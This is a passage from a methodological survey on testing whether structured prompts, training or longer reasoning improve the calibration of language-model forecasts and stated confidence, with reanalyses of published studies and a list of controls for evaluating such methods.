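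The published table for the main analysis seems to include the correction for multiple tests twice. If the frequency prompt had no effect, a result at least as strong as the one observed would occur about 1 per cent of the time. One correction raises that figure to 12.8 per cent, which the table lists as the uncorrected value, and a second raises it to 77.4 per cent. No prompt reliably beats the control even after a single correction, so the conclusion holds, but the evidence for the frequency prompt is stronger than the 77.4 per cent figure suggests.

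The experiment also can't rule out small benefits. Each difference had a margin of error of about ±0.011, so the true effect of the base-rate prompt could be anything from zero to an improvement of about 0.02. Reliably detecting an improvement of 0.005 would require roughly 950 questions like these.

### Bolder and more cautious forecasts

With the control prompt, forecasts were an average of 13.4 points from the midpoint. The Bayesian prompt increased that distance to 19.9 points, and accuracy fell. The warning against anchoring (relying too much on an initial value) reduced it to 11.9 points, and accuracy stayed the same. The step-by-step prompt and "propose, evaluate, select" made the models about equally bold, but the Brier score was slightly better than the control's with the step-by-step prompt and much worse with "propose, evaluate, select". Whether a prompt makes a model bolder or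 more cautious is therefore a poor guide to whether it improves the forecasts.

A rough calculation suggests that the Bayesian prompt did about as much harm as adding random noise to the control's forecasts. Random noise raises the Brier score of a set of forecasts, on average, by the variance of the noise. Enough noise to widen the standard deviation from 18.5 to 25.0 points would add about 0.028, close to the 0.030 increase under the Bayesian prompt. The step-by-step prompt also widened the spread, by an amount that would have added 0.015 if it were noise, but the score improved by 0.011, so some of the extra spread must have been in the right direction.

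The apparent gains from base rates could have come from lowering forecasts overall, without better judgement about any particular event. The control's average forecast was 45.3 per cent, and the base-rate prompt lowered it to 42.8. If 30 per cent of the events happened, subtracting 2.5 points from every control forecast would have improved the Brier score by 0.007, about two-thirds of the gain. A recalibrated baseline would show how much of the gain came from such a shift, but Schoenegger and colleagues compared the prompts by Brier score alone.

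### Combined and ready-made prompts

Developers rarely add only a single sentence to a prompt, so Schoenegger and colleagues ran a second study with 18 longer prompts. Some combined instructions that had done well in the first study. Others came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt-writing tools or from earlier research on forecasting with language models. The second study used the same 100 questions and added two models trained to reason before answering, o1 and o1-mini.

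The researchers tested the combined prompts on the same questions they had used to help choose the component instructions, which gave those prompts an advantage. Even so, no prompt reliably beat the control. The largest improvement was 0.009, from a prompt that asked for a base rate, pros and cons, a premortem, alternative scenarios and a frequency in 100 similar cases. Combining the base-rate and step-by-step instructions produced no gain, although each had appeared to gain 0.011 alone in a test with fewer models. In the simpler analysis, six prompts looked better than the control before correction, but none did afterwards.

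The only reliable effect was again harmful, and it came from a prompt written by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The model had to restate the question as a claim, give odds, invent two or three related claims, give new odds assuming each was true, and then settle on a final number. This raised the Brier score by 0.023, so even a prompt written by experts evidently needs testing on the model that will use it. The average forecast under this prompt was 50 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the prompt that combined base rates and frequencies.

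### Results on newer models

All six models date from 2024, and a current model might carry out Bayesian steps better or gain nothing from being told to follow them. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on Prophet Arena, which takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. They compared their default prompt with a "scaffolding" prompt that made models explain their reasoning so that another model could grade it on criteria such as use of sources and treatment of uncertainty.

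At its three reasoning settings, GPT-5's Brier score changed by −0.0012, +0.0011 and +0.0017. Changes for the other nine models ranged from −0.0186 for Grok 4 to +0.0138 for Llama 4 Scout. The scaffold did better than the default in six of the 12 results and worse in the other six, and Yang and colleagues found no significant difference for any model. They conclude that the scaffold served mainly as a structured summary. It didn't make the probabilities more accurate, but it may still help someone check the reasoning.

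Changing the prompt may have little effect on forecasts in Prophet Arena, which normally gives every model the same news summaries and current market prices. A model that mostly follows those prices will give similar answers under any prompt. Forecasts taken straight from the prices had a Brier score of 0.187, while GPT-5 at its highest setting scored 0.184.

In the most recent comparison, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the published plans of economic experiments and asked them to predict the size of the effects. The results came from papers first released after each model's training data ended. Vivalt tried two structured alternatives to the original prompt. One made the model build a reference class from relevant literature, and the other made it consider a mixture of scenarios.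 Neither improved accuracy systematically across the models.

Vivalt scored the alternatives by the squared error in the predicted effect, so the result doesn't show whether stated probabilities became better calibrated. The original prompt also gave more guidance than the control in the 2024 experiments, since it already asked for a range and told models to allow for sampling error. The result does suggest that adding reference classes and scenarios to a careful request helps little, even with much stronger models.

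An automated search for a better prompt was no more successful in at least one project. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes using a genetic algorithm to repeatedly alter forecasting prompts and keep the best, but the choice of prompt barely affected the model's performance.

### Lower calibration error with worse forecasts

Yang and colleagues also used 100 events to test different ways of asking for a probability. One method asks separately for the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't, then averages the two implied forecasts. Another asks for a yes-or-no answer ten times and weights each answer by the model's confidence in it. Each cell gives the Brier score followed by the expected calibration error (ECE).

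| Method | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.186, 0.117 | 0.173, 0.046 | 0.165, 0.020 | 0.196, 0.153 |
| Both directions | 0.180, 0.101 | 0.165, 0.028 | 0.158, 0.023 | 0.203, 0.140 |
| Ten weighted answers | 0.205, 0.091 | 0.189, 0.050 | 0.181, 0.046 | 0.214, 0.125 |

With ten weighted answers, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout had their lowest calibration errors in the table, but also their worst Brier scores. The questions were the same, so the worse Brier scores almost certainly mean that the new probabilities were less effective at separating events that happened from events that didn't. A developer who reported only ECE could present the Grok 4 result as a 22 per cent reduction in calibration error.

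Asking in both directions did better, lowering the Brier score for four of the five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also lowered ECE for four models, though not the same four. Yang and colleagues think it corrects a tendency to favour "yes". That is plausible, but most of the changes in Brier score were smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.01 that they report.

### Prompts for models that already reason

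A prompt's effect can depend on what the model does without it. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared direct prompting with seven other techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, in subjects from medicine to industrial sensors. They ran all eight prompts on eight models with no built-in reasoning and four that reason before answering.

Without built-in reasoning, the model answered 48.3 per cent of the questions correctly when prompted directly. Five techniques raised this by between 3.9 and 4.7 percentage points. Three used instructions to reason step by step, two of them with an added role or style. The other two had the model make a plan or invent similar questions first. The differences among the five techniques, at most 0.8 points, were not significant. The direct prompt allowed only the letter of the answer, so the benefit seems to come from writing out some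 reasoning, whichever steps the prompt prescribes.

With built-in reasoning, accuracy was 70.8 per cent with direct prompting and slightly lower with all seven alternatives. The only reliable difference was a drop of about three points when the model wrote a background document and then answered from it.

Preet and colleagues measured accuracy but didn't ask models how confident they were. Their results still matter for calibration, because higher accuracy alone can shrink an overconfident model's calibration gap. If most of a method's gain comes from eliciting reasoning, that gain may disappear on a model that reasons without being prompted to.

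### A claim-by-claim protocol combined with training

The protocol in *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) had better results. In their system, CURE, a model first reasons about a question and notes what it is unsure of. It then breaks its answer into separate claims and states a confidence for each, such as 0.3 for a date it can't verify. The user can choose to see only claims above a certain confidence. This is close to what many structured methods are meant to do, since the model states its doubt about particular claims.

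CURE also trains the model in several stages. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on FactBench, a test of factual accuracy in long answers:

| Version | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, token probabilities | 0.162 | 0.541 |
| Trained on corrected examples of the format | 0.137 | 0.563 |
| Then trained to write relevant, checkable claims | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| Then trained to match confidence to truth | 0.159 | 0.648 |
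| Then trained to make more true claims | 0.136 | 0.667 |

AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67, so confidence became better at separating true claims from false ones, but it is hard to attribute this gain to the structured format. The first row uses token probabilities and the others use stated confidence, so moving from the first row to the second changes the format, the training and the source of confidence together. That change added only 0.02. Further training with the same format added another 0.10.

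Testing an untrained model that follows the protocol would help isolate the effect of structure. Liu and Wang prompted Llama to follow the protocol when producing training examples, but they didn't include this setup in their main comparison. Each version also wrote its own claims, and accuracy rose from 78 per cent in the third version to 84 per cent in the last, so some of the improvement could come from claims that were easier to judge.

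ECE would have been a poor measure of progress in this training. The stage meant to match confidence to truth raised AUROC by 0.04 but left ECE almost unchanged. When Liu and Wang tried a different training algorithm for that stage, ECE fell to 0.136, the same as in the finished system, but AUROC was only 0.602. The finished system was not especially well calibrated. Its Brier score was 0.195, worse than the 0.13 it would have scored by giving every claim 84 per cent confidence.

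On biographies, the original model's confidence had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC than CURE's, although CURE's claims were true much more often (66 per cent against 46). Liu and Wang attribute the original model's better scores to its being mostly wrong and giving uniformly low confidence. That could account for a good ECE, but uniform confidence would give an AUROC of 0.5, and the original model's was 0.69. On biographies, then, the original model's token probabilities contained at least as much information about errors as CURE's stated confidence.

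### Controls for testing a method

A structured prompt can outperform a baseline prompt for reasons unrelated to its structure. Each comparison in this table tests one of those reasons.

| Comparison | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Same questions, answer format and scoring | One prompt had easier questions or more lenient marking |
| Baseline plus a line asking for calibrated probabilities | Asking for calibration is enough |
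| Baseline plus a line asking for caution | The method only lowers confidence |
| Baseline with equal tokens or samples | Extra computation or averaging produced the gain |
| Recalibrated baseline | A general shift in the numbers produced the gain |
| Method without one of its steps | One step does all the work |
| Repeated runs and rewordings | The difference is random variation |
| Several models | The effect is peculiar to one model |

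#### Questions, format and scoring

Comparing prompting techniques by their averages can mislead when the averages cover different sets of models. In ReasonLab, direct prompting averaged 60.8 per cent across all the models Preet and colleagues tried it on, but 48.3 per cent on the eight models without built-in reasoning that also ran the other techniques. The larger group included stronger models, so comparing its average with the other techniques' results would have made direct prompting look like the best choice.

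How answers are scored matters as much as the prompt. One ReasonLab technique has the model invent practice questions and answer them in the same format as the real question. Scoring the first answer in the text instead of the last changed the technique's measured accuracy by more than 30 points, several times the effect of any prompt.

Schoenegger and colleagues included a prompt that let models decline to forecast. That prompt accounted for 38 per cent of all missing forecasts, and its score covers only 238 of 400 possible comparisons. An evaluator should compare two prompts on the questions that models answered under both, and report how many went unanswered under each.

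A change of format can also make the task easier. Suppose a method adds four options to an open question, one right and three plausible but wrong. Accuracy might rise from 30 to 70 per cent because the right answer is now in the prompt. If confidence stayed at 85 per cent, the calibration gap would shrink from 55 points to 15. A fair baseline would show the same four options with no further instructions. Someone who doesn't know the answer couldn't write those options, so to be usable, the method would have to make the model propose them itself.

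#### One-line instructions

A long structured prompt is hard to justify if a single sentence works as well. One of Schoenegger and colleagues' prompts described the model as a superforecaster "known for making well-calibrated predictions". It changed the Brier score by −0.001, but it increased the forecasts' distance from the midpoint from 13.4 to 17.1 points. An evaluator therefore can't assume that such a line will have no effect, or that it will make a model more cautious.

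A prompt that simply asks for caution helps test whether a structured method does more than lower the model's confidence. If the two lower confidence by the same amount and give the same scores, the method's other steps have added nothing. This comparison requires that the request for caution actually lower confidence. In the 2024 experiments, the warning against overconfidence left the models as far from the midpoint as before, so it would have been useless as a control for caution. An evaluator should check the average confidence under this prompt and try a stronger wording if it hasn't fallen.

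#### Equal tokens and equal samples

Structured methods usually make a model write more, and some ask it for several answers. Averaging those answers can by itself improve the Brier score, where lower is better. If an event happens, forecasts of 60 and 80 per cent score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, while their average, 70 per cent, scores 0.09. An averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, because the score rises more steeply as the error grows.

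When Yang and colleagues averaged the probabilities from four wordings of their prompt, the Brier score improved on the default prompt's by 0.001 to 0.009 for all five models. These gains are small, but so are the apparent gains from the base-rate prompts. Researchers should therefore compare any method that uses four calls with the average of four baseline forecasts.

For methods that only add text, the control could be an equally long task without the supposedly useful steps. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how misleading news affects forecasts, uses a similar control. Because adding any relevant article might move a forecast, the study also adds five balanced articles per question and reports only the effect beyond theirs. In the 2024 experiments, the prompt that made models repeat the question can serve as a crude placebo. Its estimated gain of 0.006 was more than half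 that of the base-rate prompt, and the remaining 0.005 is too small for 100 questions to confirm. (The separate question of whether longer reasoning itself changes confidence needs experiments that vary its length.)

#### Recalibration and removed steps

The fairest comparison rescales both the method's probabilities and the baseline's. If the method still does better, its advantage can't come from a general shift in confidence.

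Such a shift can hide a complete loss of information. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* also describes models that, after training on questions with known outcomes, answered 50 per cent to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. If the starting model had scored 0.29, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on EDB-Bio, the change would have looked like an improvement, but a comparison with a recalibrated baseline would have shown no gain.

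Removing steps one at a time shows which ones matter. Suppose a method asks for a base rate, then rival hypotheses, then a premortem. If it scores the same without the premortem, users can drop that step to save time and tokens. Adding steps to a single instruction shows whether their gains add up. In Schoenegger and colleagues' second study, the base-rate and frequency instructions together gained only 0.004, less than either had appeared to gain alone. With MetaFaith, the hedging phrases alone produced at least half of the improvement.

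#### Repeated runs and several models

Language models can give different forecasts for the same prompt. When Vivalt reran the original prompt, Claude Fable 5's squared error fell by 8 per cent and GPT-5.1's rose by 10 per cent. A developer who had changed the prompt between those runs could easily have credited the new prompt with Claude's improvement. For one small forecaster in *The Corroboration Illusion*, forecasts moved by an average of 6 points between identical runs and 12 per cent of predictions flipped, even though each forecast was the median of five samples.

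Setting a model to choose its most likely words, as Schoenegger and colleagues did in their first study, removes much of the variation between runs of the same prompt. But it doesn't show how a slightly different wording would change the results. When Grok 4 rewrote Prophet Arena's default prompt without changing the key instructions, its own Brier score improved from 0.186 to 0.176. A new method should score better than several ordinary wordings of the baseline, since any single wording might be unusually bad.

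Testing a prompt on several models shows whether its effect is specific to one of them. With Yang and colleagues' scaffold, Grok 4 improved by 0.019 while Llama 4 Scout got worse by 0.014. Evaluators should include models with and without built-in reasoning and report each model's result separately, because an average near zero can hide gains on some models and losses on others. They should also state the model version, since a prompt that helped GPT-4o in 2024 may not help the models people use now.

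## Experiments on longer reasoning and confidence

If longer reasoning alone changes a model's confidence, an evaluator could wrongly attribute that change to the steps of a structured method. Studies of reasoning length seem to conflict, mostly because they compared different things. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason before answering state more accurate confidence than ordinary models. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models are overconfident and become more so with deeper reasoning. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) concluded that larger reasoning budgets consistently harm calibration.

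### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same bases, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two on general knowledge and four with multiple-choice questions in mathematics and other subjects. For each answer, it then chose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" (0 to 10 per cent) to "almost certain" (90 to 100 per cent).

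The study reports that reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons, but its tables show a fourth exception. They also give identical figures for Qwen3's thinking mode and another model, QwQ, on all six sets, which is almost certainly a copying error. Without the six duplicates, 26 of 30 comparisons favour reasoning.

The knowledge questions give the clearest comparison because accuracy differed least there. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen and the ordinary Qwen2.5 both got about 72 per cent right, but R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for Qwen2.5. Their AUROCs were 0.782 and 0.769, a difference small enough to be noise. Recalibrating Qwen2.5 could also have produced nearly all of the gain in the Brier score, from 0.176 to 0.157. The Brier score's reliability term is at least the square of the ECE, so removing it would bring Qwen2.5's score down to 0.159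 or lower. GLM-4's reasoning version showed a larger gain in AUROC, from 0.675 to 0.777.

Yoon and colleagues also gave ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to imitate, which is close to testing a structured prompt. On TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796 for GLM-4 and from 0.714 to 0.784 for Qwen2.5, while accuracy changed little. However, the baseline asked for the answer and the confidence in separate turns, and both models had done better when asked for both in one turn. Compared with the single-turn prompt, GLM-4's AUROC still rose by 0.121, but Qwen2.5's rose by only 0.015, and it fell by 0.024 on the other knowledge set.

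### More effort from the same model

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five question sets, asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Stated confidence was typically above 85 per cent. The researchers could vary the depth of reasoning in only two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, which they tested at low, medium and high settings.

Averaged over all questions, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, although the paper's abstract says it makes models more overconfident. Calibration improved where accuracy rose substantially. On GPQA's science questions, high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8 per cent and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 per cent. On SimpleQA's factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more.

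The abstract's claim rests partly on questions that the models got wrong at every reasoning depth. On those questions, confidence rose as the models reasoned more, and it rose more for o3-mini than for Claude. But when an evaluator looks only at wrong answers, any rise in confidence looks like worse calibration. If confidence had risen equally on right answers, rescaling could undo the change, and if it had risen more on right answers, discrimination would have improved. Mei and colleagues didn't report AUROC, which would have helped to distinguish these cases.

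Lacombe and colleagues varied the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from zero to 24,576 tokens. The model read 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and guessed whether the experts had labelled each one low, medium, high or very high confidence. In a second task, it guessed how the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified 1,053 substances and exposures.

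| Thinking budget | Climate labels guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| 64–192 tokens (best result) | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens | 41.7% |

Accuracy fell and then recovered, so the harm wasn't consistent. The model also overstated the experts' confidence, by 6 per cent with no thinking tokens and by 21 per cent with 384. On the cancer task the overstatement grew from 16 to 36 per cent.

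These figures measure how well the model reproduces the IPCC's confidence labels, not calibration in the sense used for the other studies. If the model labels a statement "high confidence" when the IPCC labelled it "medium", it has made a mistake about the state of climate science, but nobody asked how sure it was of that label. A model could guess the experts' labels badly and still report lower confidence in the guesses that were more likely to be wrong.

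In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (April 2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who score extremely high in conscientiousness, and requested an estimate with a 95 per cent interval for each. The intervals contained the true value between 9 and 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model and effort level, whereas a calibrated model's intervals would contain it 95 per cent of the time.

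With more reasoning effort, the models expressed more doubt by giving wider intervals relative to their estimates, but those intervals did not contain the true value significantly more often. Some models did benefit. For example, GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71 to 39 per cent between low and medium effort. Recalibrating the intervals on questions with known answers improved coverage far more, bringing it close to the intended 95 per cent for most combinations of model, effort and subject.

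### Why the findings differ

Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues tested only reasoning models and compared them with perfect calibration. A reasoning model can be overconfident but less so than its ordinary counterpart. R1-Distill-Qwen, for example, rarely stated less than 55 per cent. The two studies largely agree about the effect of longer reasoning. Calibration did not reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues made models reason for longer by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning.

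Question difficulty accounts for some of the remaining difference. Mei and colleagues' models got less than 40 per cent of SimpleQA right, whereas Yoon and colleagues' models got about 70 to 80 per cent of TriviaQA right. A model that always reports 90 per cent confidence will look much better calibrated on the easier set. Across Mei and colleagues' five sets, Gemini's ECE fell almost exactly in step with its rising accuracy, as it would for a model with constant high confidence.

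The way models state confidence may matter even more. Yoon and colleagues repeated their test with a plain number instead of a band. These are the results on NonambigQA, the harder of the two knowledge sets, with the ordinary model's figure first and the reasoning model's second:

| Base model | ECE, band | ECE, number | AUROC, band | AUROC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.297, 0.195 | 0.374, 0.380 | 0.720, 0.749 | 0.672, 0.770 |
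| GLM-4 | 0.246, 0.209 | 0.217, 0.306 | 0.643, 0.721 | 0.702, 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 0.302, 0.288 | 0.357, 0.330 | 0.721, 0.743 | 0.647, 0.796 |

When models gave their confidence as plain numbers, two of the three reasoning models were worse calibrated than their ordinary counterparts, but all three were clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Mei and colleagues asked for numbers and reported calibration error but not AUROC, so they could have missed that advantage. Much of the disagreement between the two studies could therefore have arisen even if they had tested the same models.

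### A second look at the reasoning

Mei and colleagues also tried a method they call introspection. After a model answers, they give its reasoning to a new session, which produces a new confidence estimate for the same answer. Because the answer can't change, any improvement in calibration must come from the new confidence estimate.

In one case, a model asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra answered 1961 with 75 per cent confidence. The correct year was 1969. In the second session, the model noted that the reasoning relied on "inexact biographical guesses" and lowered the confidence to 20 per cent.

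A neutral request to assess the reasoning slightly worsened average ECE. Telling models to look for flaws improved it, especially on SimpleQA. o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 improved, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

An instruction to find flaws could lower confidence in every answer, which would improve calibration most on a dataset where most answers are wrong. The results partly fit that explanation, since the most critical version of the prompt slightly worsened ECE on StrategyQA, where the models were more accurate. Without AUROC or a recalibrated baseline, the results don't show whether the gains came from finding real errors.

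### Doubt that stays in the reasoning

A model that states its confidence more accurately may still try to answer questions it can't. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models abstain on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the dog's weight is missing. On average, two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less often than the ordinary models they were built from, and their rate was lower even in mathematics and science.

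The researchers then capped the reasoning of one model, s1.1, at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, while abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell. The same happened with a DeepSeek model, but results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. Reading the doubts from the reasoning only partly solves the problem. When Kirichenko and colleagues let their grader see the reasoning, it also found abstentions on more questions that did have answers, particularly for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise itself, a habit close to blanket hedging.

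Yoon and colleagues tested the effect of such hedges by deleting phrases like "I think" and "maybe" from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning before asking for its confidence. On TriviaQA, calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.042 to 0.109, but AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837. The hedges had made the model less overconfident without helping it rank its answers.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, June 2026) measured whether the doubt expressed in a model's reasoning matches its internal uncertainty. It scored how decisive each step sounded and compared this with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. These were based on token probabilities, the model's internal states, and how many of ten continuations sampled from the same point agreed with the original step.

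The same text received different faithfulness scores depending on which signal the estimate used. Averaged over five sets of questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 0.73 with internal states, 0.76 with token probabilities, and 0.67 with repeated sampling. Reasoning training alone did not improve faithfulness in comparisons of matched models, and MetaFaith-style prompts mostly failed to help.

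These scores can't be compared with the lower ones typical of earlier work (0.5 to 0.7), because Gani and colleagues changed the metric to cover only the range of confidence that a model uses. If internal confidence at every step were spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9, wording that always conveyed 0.75 would score about 0.93. QwQ's wording was also a poor guide to its accuracy across subjects. The model sounded equally decisive on two sets where it got 65 and 11 per cent right.

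### Confidence before and after reasoning

Asking a model for its confidence twice can show what its reasoning contributed. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence after reading a question and again after answering it. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, its confidence before answering should be 60 per cent each time. Its confidence afterwards should ideally be close to 100 per cent on the six successful attempts and close to zero on the other four.

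Confidence stated before the reasoning can reflect only how hard the question looks. Xia and colleagues showed in a simulation that difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. If confidence stated after the reasoning separates right answers from wrong ones no better than confidence stated before it, an evaluator has no evidence that the reasoning helped the model assess its own answer.

The direction of the change is informative too. In this table, the first row gives the result for Finlay and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model on questions unlike those in its training, and the others are hypothetical:

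| Change on right answers | Change on wrong answers | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| +5.0 points | −3.6 points | Reasoning helped to identify errors |
| −10 points | −10 points | Reasoning made the model more cautious |
| +10 points | +10 points | Reasoning made the model more confident |

A developer could report the second pattern as better calibration if the model had started out overconfident.

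Finlay and colleagues also compared CALIBER with simplified versions of other training methods. One of these trained a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence only before reasoning. On mathematics problems, the model's confidence had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508, so it was well calibrated but almost useless for finding errors. Its Brier score of 0.143 is nearly what the model would get by always stating its overall accuracy of 83 per cent. CALIBER's confidence after reasoning had nearly the same ECE, 0.022, but an AUROC of 0.797.

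CALIBER's advantage over the best methods that ask for confidence only afterwards was mostly in calibration, and two of those methods had slightly higher AUROCs on the same problems. Taking two confidence readings is therefore useful in an evaluation because it helps diagnose a method, whether or not it improves the final number. Evaluators should take the first reading in a separate session, because a model that has already written "60 per cent" may stay near that figure.

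### How an early guess could raise confidence

One explanation for overconfidence after long reasoning is that a model commits to a guess too early. Each new sentence depends on the text so far, so later sentences tend to support the guess. The model then states its confidence after a long and consistent argument. If the guess was wrong, the argument has raised the model's confidence without improving its accuracy. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) formalizes this idea and calls it hypothesis lock-in.

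There is good evidence that models often settle on an answer early. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests this by cutting off the reasoning after each sentence and asking the model for its answer. If the answer has stopped changing, the remaining text probably didn't determine it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracks confidence in the answer through 3,119 chains of reasoning and finds that a single sentence usually accounts for most of the rise in confidence. A Gemma 4 model often reached that sentence after 13 to 23 per cent of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. But early commitment is harmless when the answer is right, and it doesn't necessarily cause overconfidence.

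Early errors also tend to persist. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that final accuracy was 40 per cent lower on average when the first step pointed to a wrong answer. Hard questions could produce this pattern even if early errors didn't cause later ones, because they make both the first step and the final answer more likely to be wrong. The drop remained among questions of broadly similar difficulty, but that doesn't fully rule out this explanation.

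Direct evidence that models grow more confident in a wrong guess is more limited. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" and was still wrong. The study also describes models inventing details that support their first belief.

In a more controlled test, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to remove the alternatives it had considered and the points where it changed course, leaving only the text that supported its answer. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on both knowledge sets, but ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161 on TriviaQA and from 0.195 to 0.341 on NonambigQA. AUROC also fell. One-sided reasoning made the model more confident without making it more accurate, as the early-commitment explanation predicts. The edited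 text was also shorter, so a control of equal length would help rule out length as the cause.

This suggests that a method's effect on confidence depends on what the extra text contains. Making a model examine rival answers might reduce overconfidence, while having it collect support for its first guess might increase it.

*Martingale Score* (2025) measures entrenchment without needing the right answers. It tests whether a model's first belief predicts how reasoning will change that belief. For a rational reasoner it shouldn't, because any predictable change should already be part of the first belief. The score is positive if confidence usually rises for claims that start at 70 per cent and falls for those that start at 30. But a model whose first beliefs were too cautious would show the same pattern as it corrected them, so the score can't replace checking the model's beliefs against the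 right answers.

The strongest evidence against a general lock-in comes from mathematics. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, inserted a false correction into a small model's reasoning at 90 points where it already had the right answer. The model was right 32 per cent of the time when forced to answer immediately and 94 per cent of the time when allowed to continue, almost the same as without the false correction. However, a model can recheck its work in mathematics, and this one had already found the right answer. Recovery may be harder when a model starts with a wrong guess about an obscure fact. The study also didn't measure stated confidence.

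### Comparing short and long reasoning

Zhou and colleagues' main finding is that measurements of the effects of reasoning length can mislead. Suppose a model is working on four problems and currently has the right answer to three. It finishes two of those three and keeps working on the other two problems. Accuracy among the unfinished problems drops from 75 to 50 per cent, although no answer has changed.

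This kind of selection explained every decline they found across six reasoning models. For one small model, accuracy among unfinished problems fell by 8.3 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on the problems it was still working on rose by 8.5 points, but easier problems left the group as the model finished them, which lowered the group's accuracy by 16.8 points. Further reasoning did sometimes spoil a right answer. When the model continued from 379 places where it had the right answer, accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average, with most of the losses on a few problems.

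The same selection could distort measured calibration. An overconfident model has a larger ECE on hard questions, and hard questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so its long answers would look worse calibrated even if length had no effect.

Unanswered questions can also distort comparisons between reasoning budgets. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable response to 89 per cent of Hobor and colleagues' questions, mostly because it ran out of tokens. At high effort it answered all of them, and its median error rose from 6 to 24 per cent. Hobor and colleagues attribute such results to the questions answered at low effort being easier. Comparisons between budgets, like those between prompts, should therefore cover only the questions that the model answered under every condition compared.

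## Audits of claimed gains

Anyone checking a claim that a method gives calibrated conclusions needs to know what the developer promised, what evidence the developer offered, and whether anyone compared the conclusions with known outcomes. For many published prompts and skills, nobody has made that comparison. Even the measurements that a developer publishes may not support the claim.

### Two published reasoning skills

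DESi Review is a skill that makes Claude review a paper claim by claim. Ordinary code first picks out sentences that look like claims. Claude then labels each of the stronger ones as supported, overstated, unsupported or not a claim, and the program produces no report if any label is missing. In the forum thread *DESi Review*, Rentschler said the fixed procedure was meant to make reviews easier to audit, not to make Claude's judgements correct, and asked for examples where it made reviews worse.

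A forum user had Claude Sonnet 5 review the same paper twice, once with the skill and once with an ordinary request. The user thought the ordinary review found more of the important methodological problems, but the skill's review was easier to trace. The user had no answer key, so couldn't score either review for correctness. Claude labelled 58 sentences, judged that 25 were not claims, and marked 30 of the other 33 as supported. Unless the paper was that sound, labels this uniform do little to help a reader decide which claims to check.

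The user and Rentschler also found that Claude had written its own shortened version of the paper before the code extracted anything. That version contained 83 apparent claims, while Rentschler's conversions of the full paper contained between 93 and 128. Two runs on the same paper may therefore use quite different texts.

After further blind tests, Rentschler withdrew the central claims about DESi, the framework behind the skill, and discontinued the project. On one benchmark, a trivial control did as well as DESi, and the only advantage DESi had shown disappeared after a small improvement to the baseline prompt. Several earlier benchmarks had given DESi already labelled information, so they tested whether it followed rules rather than whether it judged claims well. Rentschler gave no figures for these tests.

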